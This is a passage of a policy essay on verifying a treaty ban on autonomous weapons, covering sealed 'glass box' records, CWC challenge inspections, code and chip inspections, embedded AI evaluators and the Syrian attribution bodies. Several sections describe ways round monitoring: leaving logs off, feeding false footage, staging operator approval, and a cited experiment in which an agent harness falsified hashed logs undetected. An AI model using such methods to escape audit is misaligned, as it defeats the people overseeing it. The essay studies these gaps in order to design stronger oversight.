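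Random checks work much less well against rare violations. If one attack in 1,000 breaks the rule, 100 checks find a violation only about 10% of the time, and the organisation would need about 3,000 checks to raise that to 95%. An army that switched to autonomous attack only for a few important targets would probably escape detection. Checks also fail more often when violations are hard to recognise. If investigators can spot only half of them, 100 checks of the army with the 2% rate find one about 63% of the time.

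This arithmetic doesn't cover attacks the army never logged. Suppose it carries out 10,000 attacks and leaves the glass boxes off for the 200 that are unlawful. The organisation could open all 9,800 records and find nothing wrong.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a result about companies' software agents that also applies to this problem. If an agent's owner could add one forbidden action without changing any record that someone else controls, the outside records would look the same with or without that action, so nobody could soundly conclude from them that every action complied. Signatures and hashes on the owner's records don't help. A single authenticated violation, however, is enough to refute a claim of full compliance. By the same reasoning, sealed records could be used to prove that an army committed a particular breach, but not, without outside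 evidence, that it committed none.

The organisation can avoid part of the problem by picking 100 strikes from hospital records, satellite images and witnesses' reports, and asking the army for its record of each. If 2% of strikes have no record, it has the same 87% chance of finding at least one of them. Matching times wouldn't be enough, because an army that makes 6,600 strikes a day makes one every 13 seconds on average, so nearly every explosion would have a code from about the same time. The army would have to hand over the video of each strike, because a video of another attack would show the wrong place.

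This works well for the convoy strike because the accused government has already admitted that the drone was its own. It must therefore either produce a sealed record or explain why it has none. If it could deny the strike, it could also deny that any record should exist.

### Weapons outside the system

A state could also keep a stock of weapons that never had glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation. They also argue that an effective autonomous weapon needs extensive development and testing, which a state would struggle to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) expects the risk of discovery to outweigh the uncertain military benefit of cheating.

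The argument about testing is weaker now than it was in 2013. Kallenborn points out that a simple autonomous weapon now requires only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball guns that select targets automatically. A secret programme for a large autonomous aircraft might still attract attention, but a workshop that loads different software onto ordinary attack drones might not, so the objection stands.

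Registration would still help anyone who recovered a drone. If the treaty required a glass box on every weapon, an intact drone without one would be evidence of a breach, and investigators wouldn't need to work out what its software had done. This advantage would disappear if the treaty exempted cheap drones.

### Records that are missing

Some records will disappear without any cheating, because armies lose drones and the enemy bombs control stations. Frequently transferring records to a national server would limit these losses. But if the army loses the original record, the code held by the organisation proves only that the record once existed.

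An army could pretend to have lost the records that would incriminate it. Zhao suggests that when a log is missing, auditors should leave open whether a violation occurred and report the missing log as a separate failure. The organisation could also watch for too many losses. If an army honestly loses 5% of its records, and each loss is independent, the chance that five or more of 20 requested records are missing is only about 0.3%. But one bombed server could destroy thousands of records at once, so the organisation would need to ask how the records were lost before drawing a conclusion.

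Armies also make attacks they can't confirm. A Ukrainian drone operator told NV that his unit flew missions 10 or 15 kilometres behind enemy lines, and that the missions it couldn't confirm didn't count for points. Under a treaty, such an attack might leave the army without the record it needed to defend itself against an allegation.

### Records that are false

A hash can reveal later changes to a record, but it can't show whether the record was true when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay*, using software that runs AI agents and records what they do. They added a chain of hashes to one such program's records and made the program falsify them in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the AI model in half the runs and inventing a sentence in the other half. The hashes passed the check in all 28 runs.

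The researchers then compared records with a ledger they kept outside the program. On one set of runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading was much less effective, with the best AI reader noticing about half of the altered records and the human panel about a third.

Gubrud and Altmann's two glass boxes only partly provide such an outside record. If the weapon's box detects a shot with its own sensor, the army can't easily hide the shot. But the army's equipment supplies the video, and the box would hash whatever it received. An army could feed the console old footage, though it would have to match the drone's data and what witnesses saw on the road. During a visit, inspectors can check that the boxes are properly installed, but they can't check what the army connects to them afterwards.

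Ukraine's points system has accepted false entries even when there was video. *Destruction rating*, by the journalist Yurii Butusov, describes a brigade that reported the most destroyed targets in its area in December 2024. It had counted the same dead soldier several times and claimed two assault groups and an armoured vehicle that its attacks had not destroyed. The video showed that the two groups had survived, but the entries stayed in the database until other units in the area raised doubts. After a review, the brigade lost 300 points, and neighbouring units gained the right to check each other's reports.

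Ukraine also has a separate government fund verify the results, according to *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026), another announcement by its defence ministry. Under a treaty, armies would be tempted to hide attacks rather than invent them. The nearby units best placed to notice a hidden attack would belong to the same army, so outside evidence would have to come from the enemy, bystanders or an inspector.

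### Staged operators and empty approvals

An army could also put a soldier at the console and let the software choose. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. They rely on the keys, the camera and the codes to make forgery hard.

The hash works against records faked after the attack, because it fixes the record within seconds. It works less well if human control is staged during the attack. For example, the software picks a truck, a light comes on, and the soldier presses a button. The drone fires a second later, but it would have fired even if he had not pressed it. Every code in the record still matches, and the times are in the right order.

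*A-Tag* (2026) deals with a simpler form of this problem. A valid digital signature doesn't show that a human was present when the device signed, so the system checks for a live person before signing. The same check at a console would stop a program from pressing the button or a commander from leaving his key in the slot all day, but the soldier in the performance would pass it.

By comparing many records, investigators might catch an operator who presses the button automatically. If he presses it 0.8 seconds after the light comes on in every one of 500 attacks, he probably isn't choosing anything. Records of the attacks he refused would also help, but the scheme records only attacks that took place. A treaty could fix this by requiring armies to seal a record whenever the software proposes a target, whatever the operator decides.

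The command should also name the target. Zhao distinguishes between an agent's own note that a user clicked "confirm" and an independently recorded approval that specifies the recipient and the document. A weapon's record could likewise tie the operator's command to the image of one marked truck. Investigators could then tell whether the drone hit the truck the operator approved, which a record of a button press alone wouldn't show.

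Even an honest operator may approve a target without judging it. Gubrud and Altmann address this with a strict rule: the commander must have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and must hold fire otherwise. Under this rule, a record showing that the operator saw only a software-drawn box around a blurred shape would be evidence of a breach. Armies are unlikely to accept the rule because it would also prohibit many weapons they now regard as human-controlled.

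Under a looser rule, the records would still be valuable because investigators could see what was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it. But they could not see what the operator understood, which Zhao lists among the things that even complete records cannot establish.

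## Would states let inspectors in?

If an army keeps sealed records, they are on its own premises, along with most other evidence of how it used AI. The CWC has a procedure, called a challenge inspection, for entering places that a government would rather keep closed. Governments negotiated the procedure in great detail and have rehearsed it many times, but apparently none has ever requested a challenge inspection.

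### How a challenge inspection works

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can ask the OPCW to inspect any place that another member controls, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The requesting state must identify the site and explain why it suspects a violation, but it doesn't have to be the victim of an attack.

The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of its 41 members (31 votes) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that excluding them has the same effect as two votes for the inspection, because the threshold is three-quarters of all members, not just those present. His report describes a workshop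 where 28 experts talked through a hypothetical inspection step by step.

Part X of the Verification Annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets a deadline for each step. For a site that the accused state has not declared, these are the latest times, counted from the inspectors' arrival at an airport or other point of entry:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
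| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the accused state which site it will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The accused state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The accused state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The inspectors reach the perimeter and start watching the exits themselves |
| 108 hours | The accused state lets the inspectors in |
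| 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless the accused state agrees to extend it |

With the minimum notice, the accused state can therefore wait five days (120 hours) after learning which site the inspectors want to see before letting them in. Tucker reports that the US Department of Defense regards the 108 hours as an absolute right, though others dispute this.

Several rules are meant to stop evidence from leaving in the meantime. Inspectors can film the exits, check lorries on their way out, and take air and soil samples in a strip 50 metres wide around the site. They may not search people or private cars. In one trial at a chemical plant, the shift changed during the inspection and dozens of vehicles drove out, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on large lorries carrying drums. That approach would probably work less well for AI, because a hard drive, unlike a chemical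 reactor, fits in a private car.

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see. The agreed limits, known as managed access, protect unrelated secrets. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. It may also restrict laboratory tests to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is not part of a violation. For example, it might lift a corner of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

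Britain tested these rules at its own government sites and concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow inspectors some form of access. That is encouraging, but these were rehearsals by a host that wanted inspections to work.

An investigation of alleged use, under Part XI, sends inspectors to the area of the attack instead. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that they probably couldn't enter the factories and depots that supplied the attack unless these were in the affected area. He also argues that Syria would never have requested an investigation of its own attacks. That was less of an obstacle than he suggests, because Article IX lets any other member request one, and the OPCW then follows the rules for alleged use.

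This division between the two procedures is a problem for AI, because the best evidence of who chose the target is likely to be in the control station, the kind of place a challenge inspection would visit. An AI treaty would need to let inspectors visit the attacker's own sites to ask about a past attack.

### Why has nobody requested one?

Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, found that no state had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2021, and there is no sign of a request since. The OPCW still prepares for one, and described its preparations in its July 2025 *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*. Britain could have requested an inspection when it pressed Russia over chemical weapons in March 2026, but it used a milder part of Article IX, under which a state sends questions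 through the Executive Council and the accused state has ten days to answer. The UK government insisted in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that Russia "must respond comprehensively".

States have made many accusations. In 2000 the United States said that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. Iran denied it. Cuba accused the United States of violating the treaty at its base in Guantanamo Bay. None of these governments asked for an inspection. Accusing another state is easy, and it doesn't oblige the accuser to accept the result of an inquiry.

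One common explanation is fear of retaliation, since a state that sends inspectors to a rival's base may soon have inspectors at its own. Greengarden suggests that several states could make a joint request so that none becomes the obvious target. He also expects the Executive Council to reject a retaliatory request as frivolous. But he argues elsewhere that opponents could hardly find the 31 votes needed to block an American request against Syria. The same threshold would have protected a retaliatory request from Syria, because 11 members could have saved it by not voting to block it. The fear is therefore reasonable, though managed access limits how much a retaliatory inspection would reveal.

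Governments may also fear exposing their intelligence sources. The treaty sets no standard of evidence and doesn't require the accuser to name its sources, but inspectors need precise information to search a large site in 84 hours. Tucker's experts expected anything told to the Executive Council to leak. Tucker thought this risk might explain American caution over Iran, where the evidence was secret.

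It explains much less about Syria. After the attack on Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. They fired 76 missiles at one of them, the Barzah research centre near Damascus. The bombing revealed that they suspected these sites, though not how they had come to suspect them. Greengarden argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection.

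Barzah also shows why they might have feared an inspection that found nothing. The OPCW had already inspected it twice under a separate decision about Syria, most recently in November 2017. The inspectors found no listed chemicals in their samples and saw nothing that broke the treaty. Another clean report would have helped President Bashar al-Assad claim innocence. Greengarden replies that a state can request as many inspections as it likes. That is legally true, but a second request would be harder to defend after a first inspection found nothing, and the Executive Council can consider charging a state for an abusive request.

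An inspection that finds no sign of chemical weapons doesn't show that a building never held any. The OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 that it would inspect Barzah on 29 January. Syria asked for a postponement because of security concerns, and the inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the first notice and did not inspect every area. A challenge inspection would have cut that wait to about five days, which is still enough time to remove a few cylinders of chlorine. Removing every trace of a nerve agent is harder. Greengarden mentions a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard agent in an Iraqi village more than four years after an attack.

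States also ignored another route, which helps to test these explanations. In 2013 the Executive Council created a special inspection procedure for Syria. A member could name a suspicious site, and inspectors would go there without delay unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations could settle the matter. Bertha found no record that anyone had used it. Fear of retaliation was probably not the main obstacle, because Syria could have retaliated under Article IX but not through this procedure. An accuser would still have had to reveal what it knew and risk inspectors finding nothing. From 2014 governments also had an easier option, because the FFM could investigate attacks without a formal accusation from any state.

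Inspectors did have something to find in Syria. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, recalls that Assad kept using chemical weapons after the OPCW had verified the destruction of his declared stockpile. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave OPCW experts unrestricted access to 23 sites, Arab News reported. In January 2026, the OPCW visited a military base with undeclared items, some of which it thought might count as chemical weapons. By September it had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). This shows how much more inspectors can learn when the host wants them to find things. It doesn't prove that a challenge inspection in 2018 would have succeeded, because the accusers might have named the wrong sites.

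The procedure becomes harder to use the longer states leave it unused. The first request will attract enormous attention, and a failure could discredit the procedure. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by starting with routine or random visits, so that sending inspectors would not amount to an accusation.

### What would inspectors of AI weapons examine?

Inspectors can't measure compliance directly. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that they have to translate a legal question into technical questions and answer those with methods that give clear, repeatable results. For a chemical plant, one such question is whether a tank contains an ingredient of sarin.

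Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares inspecting AI models with inspecting Soviet missiles. The SS-20 and the SS-25 had an identical first stage, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors measured neutrons to tell them apart. An AI model gives off no such signal, and inspectors can't determine from its weights and code whether it would obey an order to hold fire.

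It may be easier to answer the narrower question of where the command to attack can come from. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an inspection method based on this question. Its proposals cover military hardware such as drones.

Under his plan, a state would divide a weapon's computer system into two kinds of zone. The parts that AI must not control, such as the one that releases a missile, would be "verification zones", and inspectors could read their code. Everything else could stay closed in "quarantine zones", which inspectors would assume contain AI. A checkpoint between the zones, which would be a short program, would accept commands only from approved sources. Inspectors would then trace the firing command. If it could come only from an operator, AI in the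 closed parts could not have given it, but if a closed part could send it, inspectors could not rule out AI control.

A state could therefore keep its navigation software, its fuel system and even its operating system secret. The checkpoint could let a navigation AI pass on a target's coordinates but block any firing command from that AI.

This works best for a drone that fires a missile. The convoy drone attacks by flying into its target and exploding, so its steering is part of the weapon. If inspectors had to open the steering software, the state would have much less left to keep secret. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that engineers may not be able to separate the parts of some existing systems, and that states would probably have to introduce his design gradually, in new ones.

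Even a perfect checkpoint would prove only that a human had to press the button, not that he exercised any judgement.

Mittelsteadt's second proposal is to look for AI chips. Inspectors could do this without reading any code, so armies might accept it more easily. If the part that controls the weapon has no AI chip and isn't connected to the rest of the system, AI probably doesn't control the weapon. He recommends this only as a first check, because an ordinary processor may be enough to run AI on a small drone.

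Both checks show only what the weapon is like on the day of the visit. Mittelsteadt suggests storing a cryptographic hash of the approved code and comparing it with a new hash at the next visit to find out whether the state has changed the software. But an army could load different code for an attack and restore the approved version afterwards, so he also suggests a device that hashes the code from time to time and broadcasts the result. That would make cheating harder, but few commanders would want a drone that sends extra radio signals over enemy territory.

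The CWC's rules on managed access would need major changes to suit these inspections. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still sample the tanks if the host covers its computers, but covering the computers in a drone control station would hide nearly all the evidence. An AI treaty would have to list what the host may never cover, such as the code that controls the firing command and the orders and logs for the attack under investigation.

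The inspectors would also need different skills. Tucker noted in 2002 that the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing and could not hire outsiders for a challenge inspection. His experts expected inspectors to examine hard disks only as far as their own knowledge allowed.

### What a data centre could reveal

Some military AI runs in data centres, far from any weapon. Research on inspecting data centres has focused on how people build AI systems. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet ready.

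Past use is much harder to detect than training because it may need very little computing. Suppose a state trains a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days. That takes 7.2 million chip-hours, and the electricity use alone might reveal it. If the finished model then examines 60 possible targets on one chip, at one second each, the job takes one minute. Nobody could detect that from an electricity bill or a count of the chips.

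Help Net Security suggests monitoring how much computing each country devotes to military AI, much as inspectors now monitor nuclear material. This could reveal a large secret programme, but it would not show whether an officer approved a particular strike.

For that, as after an AI-run cyberattack, inspectors would need the activity logs and, ideally, the exact version of the model so that they could run it again. They could also check whether the model's logged answers matched the orders sent to the drone unit.

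All of this depends on the records surviving until the inspectors arrive. An administrator can delete a log in seconds, and inspectors could take five days to get there. Watching the gates would not help, because data can leave through a cable and the administrator may be in another city. The treaty would have to forbid deletion from the moment the state received notice, and ideally require an immediate sealed copy of the records. These measures would be too late if the state had deleted the records straight after the attack, so inspections would work much better alongside a rule requiring armies to seal their records at the time of an attack.

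A perimeter is also poorly suited to inspecting AI, because the records of one system may be spread over several buildings or countries. For a chemical site, the requesting state draws the perimeter on a map, at least ten metres outside the buildings. A request about an AI system would have to name the system and the period in question, and oblige the accused state to produce the records wherever it stores them.

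### Source code and secrecy

Turkey has already objected to part of this. Before the Geneva expert group adopted its final report in September 2026, Turkey's delegate said that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contained no inspection scheme, so Turkey was objecting in advance. It has a commercial reason to object, because the company that makes the Kargu-2 is Turkish.

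Mittelsteadt's first proposal conflicts directly with Turkey's position because it requires inspectors to read some source code. Using a hash would not resolve this conflict, because a hash is of little use unless somebody has first checked what the code does. Looking for chips would be easier to reconcile with Turkey's position.

Turkey's statement did not mention orders, flight logs or the video on an operator's screen, which would be more useful than training data to anyone investigating a particular strike. A treaty could leave out training data and still be almost as useful for investigating past attacks. Turkey might still object that a log reveals how its technology works.

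### What AI companies have agreed to

AI companies have recently given outsiders a great deal of access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

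OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In some ways these arrangements go further than a challenge inspection. An evaluator based inside a company can notice changes over months, whereas OPCW inspectors would have 84 hours. The evaluator also doesn't need an accusation to ask questions, and the company has less chance to hide evidence because the evaluator is already there.

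The OPCW's inspectors would have more control over their report, however. An inspected state can ask the OPCW to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW decides whether to agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have the right to make redactions themselves. An honest company might redact only trade secrets and security details, but in an investigation of an alleged crime, readers would have to trust the accused not to remove anything important. An AI treaty should therefore follow the OPCW's rule and give inspectors the final decision.

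A company also has more to gain from openness than an army does. It wants customers and regulators to trust its products, and it can choose evaluators it is comfortable with. An army's inspectors would come from an international body and might include citizens of unfriendly states. The CWC partly addresses this by barring citizens of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. States can also exclude inspectors from certain countries in advance.

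Military secrets are more dangerous to share than the workings of a company's chatbot, which might lose the company sales if a rival learned them. An enemy that learned the convoy drone recognised trucks by their canvas covers could take the covers off. The target profile and the drone's error rate are central to an investigation, but they are also what an enemy would most like to know.

Rehearsals of challenge inspections suggest that militaries cooperate poorly with inspectors. Tucker reports that some of the best briefings for inspectors came from chemical companies during routine visits. Among the worst were those at US military sites during exercises, where briefers tended to say as little as possible even though the United States was neither at war with the inspecting side nor seriously accused of anything.

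Access to companies doesn't solve the problem of access to militaries either, because when an army runs a company's model on a closed network, only the army has the logs. An evaluator at the company could report that the model tends to mistake lorries for military trucks, but investigators would still have to ask the army whether anyone checked the model's answer before the convoy strike.

An army might agree more readily to let inspectors in if they came several months later, which is how long Altmann expects it to take before anyone opens sealed records. Without sealed records, the army would have time to rewrite its account.

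## Who would investigate, and what if a powerful state objects?

An army's decision to open its logs depends partly on who sent the inspectors and on whether a friendly government can withdraw them. The clearest example is the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM). The Security Council created it unanimously in August 2015, and Russia ended it 27 months later by vetoing extensions of its mandate.

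### How the JIM ended

Russia voted for the JIM in 2015 and supported extending it in 2016. Russia became increasingly critical after the JIM held the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks (Human Rights Watch, 2017). In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have sanctioned Syria over those findings. In April, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the attack on Khan Sheikhoun.

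The JIM's mandate ran until 17 November 2017. On 13 October a Russian ambassador said his government would study the forthcoming report on Khan Sheikhoun, since the Council would soon have to decide whether to extend the JIM. Human Rights Watch called Russia's position blackmail. The United States pressed for an early vote, and on 24 October, two days before the report's release, Russia vetoed a one-year extension. Russia had let the investigators know that their jobs depended on what they found, although it isn't unreasonable to read a report before renewing the mandate of the people who wrote it.

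After the report blamed Syria, Russia vetoed two more drafts to extend the JIM. On 16 November, Russia and Bolivia voted against an American draft for a one-year extension, and China and Egypt abstained, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. The other 11 members supported it. The next day, Russia vetoed a Japanese draft for an extension of only 30 days, according to UN News' *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons*. Twelve members voted for it.

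Russia's stated objections concerned the JIM's methods, including its decision not to visit Khan Sheikhoun. Russia proposed an alternative and then withdrew it, but Bolivia put it to a vote. The proposal would have extended the JIM for a year but required it to set aside its finding on Khan Sheikhoun and investigate again at the site. Four members voted for it and seven voted against.

Mulet, the JIM's head, told the Council that his team took great care to make its methods technically and scientifically sound. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the JIM seemed to have used the same methods in every case. Yet in 2016 Russia's ambassador was pleased with the finding against Islamic State but had "very serious questions" about the two against Syria.

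That inconsistency suggests that Russia cared more about who was blamed than about the methods. It doesn't refute the criticisms, some of which were fair. But accepting the Russian alternative would have set a precedent for Council members to have unwelcome findings set aside. Closing the JIM also stopped its work on cases where nobody had found fault with it. For instance, the FFM had already confirmed the use of sarin at Ltamenah on 30 March 2017, but no international body named those responsible until April 2020.

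### The vote of June 2018

Early in 2018, Russia and the United States each proposed a successor to the JIM. Neither succeeded, and the Russian delegation did not attend the March meeting on the American proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Collateral Damage?*. Meanwhile, individual governments largely had to judge for themselves who was responsible. France launched a partnership of states against impunity for chemical weapons use.

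Britain then led a group of states that took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. At a special session on 27 June 2018, the CWC's members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. This decision created the IIT. Under the CWC's rules, such a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and this one had 77%.

Russia and its supporters argued that the vote was unlawful. They said the CWC does not give the OPCW's staff the task of assigning blame, so members could add that task only by amending the treaty. They also said that judging responsibility was the Security Council's role.

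The objection has some force. Inspectors must report information that might help identify where a chemical came from, but that is different from naming whoever released it. But the CWC also forbids every member to use chemical weapons, and it empowers the Conference of the States Parties, in which all members vote, to take the measures needed to ensure compliance. The Conference could hardly ensure compliance if its staff could report that someone had used chemical weapons but not who. And because a single negative vote defeats an amendment to the CWC, on Russia's reading Syria alone could have prevented the OPCW from naming it. An AI treaty could avoid this argument by authorizing its investigators from the start to identify who broke the rules.

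### What happened to Syria

In its first report, in April 2020, the IIT blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks at Ltamenah. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons it still had, and correct its 2013 declaration. The decision passed by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. It needed 28 votes, two-thirds of the Council's 41 members, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained, although Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) describes the vote as a large majority.

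Syria did none of the three things. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, the Oman Observer reported. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation. It remained a member, kept all its obligations and could still attend meetings. No member state had been penalised this way before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic".

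The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, 19 months after rebels overthrew Assad. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete everything the Council had demanded first, and it had not. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, reports in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* (2026) that 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still unresolved on 29 June. The Council could restore the rights anyway because the Conference had allowed it in November 2025 to do so in view of "any progress made". That decision, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (OPCW, 2025), states that it sets no precedent.

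Members were probably right to relax the condition. The new government was cooperating with inspectors, and in June 2026 it added facilities, materials and munitions to the declaration that Assad's officials had left incomplete. If members had kept punishing it for the old government's omissions, it would have had less reason to go on cooperating. But the suspension didn't bring about that cooperation. Assad defied it for more than three years, and Syria began to cooperate only after he fell.

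### Why a finding is not a conviction

None of these decisions punished an individual. The IIT needed only reasonable grounds to link the Kafr Zita attack to a Syrian air force helicopter. To convict the pilot, a court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt that he flew the helicopter and knew what it was carrying. The pilot's lawyers would also have the right to challenge the evidence, including witnesses whose identities the IIT keeps secret.

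Syria is now preparing for trials over chemical weapons use. In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* (2026), Abdulghany argues that prosecutors should not bring chemical weapons charges against a detainee unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence. Having served at an airbase linked to chemical attacks would not be enough.

Syria's courts have made an uneven start. *A Sentence in Damascus and An Accused in Moscow* (Abdulghany and Roth, 2026) calls Assad's conviction in his absence a milestone, but says that "glaring problems" plagued the trial. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *Fair-trial shortcomings in Syria’s transitional justice process* (2026) criticises other prominent trials. Its criticism is more credible because the centre helps the prosecution find witnesses and documents, and so has no obvious reason to discredit the cases.

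Bringing cases before other courts has been difficult. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, and Russia and China vetoed a Security Council referral in 2014, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Twelve Years On* explains. That left national courts in countries such as France, Germany and Sweden, which can try some international crimes committed abroad. French judges issued a warrant for Assad's arrest over the Ghouta attack in 2023. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was a serving head of state when it was issued. Judges issued a new warrant within days because he was no longer in office.

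The General Assembly helped these courts in 2016, when it created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) by majority vote. The IIIM collects evidence and builds cases but cannot prosecute anyone, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *The OPCW Provides the Next Opening for States to Advance Accountability*. Evidence gathered while Russia was protecting Assad's government can still reach a court years later through the IIIM.

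Syria's remaining chemical weapons are evidence too, but the OPCW wants to destroy them quickly because they are dangerous. Abdulghany therefore asks that inspectors document each site before the weapons are destroyed and keep samples with a proper chain of custody. If an AI treaty required an army to delete an unlawful targeting program, investigators would likewise need a sealed copy before it was deleted.

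In the convoy case, a treaty organisation could find that a state had broken the ban without knowing whether the operator, the commander or the people who configured the software were at fault. A criminal court tries individuals, so it would need proof of what each defendant did and knew.

### Did naming the attacker deter anyone?

In 2017 Human Rights Watch called official attribution a "crucial deterrent" and warned that the perpetrators would take a Russian veto as permission for more attacks. The dates of the attacks give this argument little support.

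The JIM first blamed the Syrian government in August 2016. In the 15 months from then until the JIM closed, government forces carried out five of the attacks that the JIM or the IIT attributed to them. They carried out two more, at Saraqib and Douma, in the five months after it closed. The rate was therefore about the same, at one attack every three months before the closure and one every two and a half months after it. These numbers are too small to show whether the JIM deterred attacks, and they include only attacks that investigators took up and attributed. There might also have been more attacks without the JIM.

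Neither body has attributed an attack later than Douma, in April 2018. The creation of the IIT two months later may have helped deter further attacks. But the United States, Britain and France had also bombed Syrian sites that April, and the government was winning the war and needed chlorine less. We can't tell from a single case which of these mattered.

Ukraine is a poor test of whether attribution deters, because the OPCW has confirmed that tear gas was present there but has not identified who used it. The American think tank FDD (2025) describes the OPCW's results as confirming Russian violations, which goes beyond what the OPCW found.

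Violators also have less to fear from an investigator that might run out of money. Koblentz reports that in 2026 the United States halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The OPCW's Director-General estimated that the work in Syria would need an extra €12.3 million in 2027. A large contributor can therefore weaken an investigation by withdrawing funding, without vetoing it.

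### What the Geneva texts provide

The December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons, written by a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, leaves investigations to the state that used the weapon. States "must ensure effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. The draft doesn't specify who should receive the reports or provide for an international investigation.

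In the convoy case, the accused government would therefore examine its own drone unit. It would have access to the logs, the target profile and the operator, which outsiders might never get. But it would also have a strong incentive to conclude that a human chose the target, and no clear duty to publish its reasons. The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike has the same weakness.

The final report of September 2026 does not provide for international investigators. When its chair presented it to governments, he mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability but no such investigators, according to a United Nations transcript. It is unclear whether the clause on internal investigations kept its December wording. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted.

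Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye had already said that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. Because the CCW works by consensus, either country could stop it from creating an inspectorate.

In an essay for the Alva Myrdal Centre, Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the top level, an independent body checks what states do. At the next level, states report on themselves, and at the one below that, they can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight at all. The December draft would reach the second level at best.

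The 40% figure gives a nineteenth-century agreement the same weight as the CWC, so it is not a forecast for AI. The trend is more worrying, because states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues think such agreements need some trust between rivals who each feel highly vulnerable, and that this combination has disappeared.

### Which institution could do the work?

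If Geneva does not produce an investigator, governments have several other models. The table compares them as they might work for AI.

| Institution | Who can start an investigation | Who can block it | Access | Expertise in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly mandate like the UNSGM | The Secretary-General, at a member state's request | The accused state, by refusing entry | By consent | Experts on call, whom states would have to nominate |
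| Treaty organisation like the OPCW | A member state | A large majority of its council, if it follows the CWC | A legal right, but only in member states | Permanent staff, once trained |
| Security Council body like the JIM | The Council | Any permanent member | The Council can order states to cooperate | Staff hired for the task |
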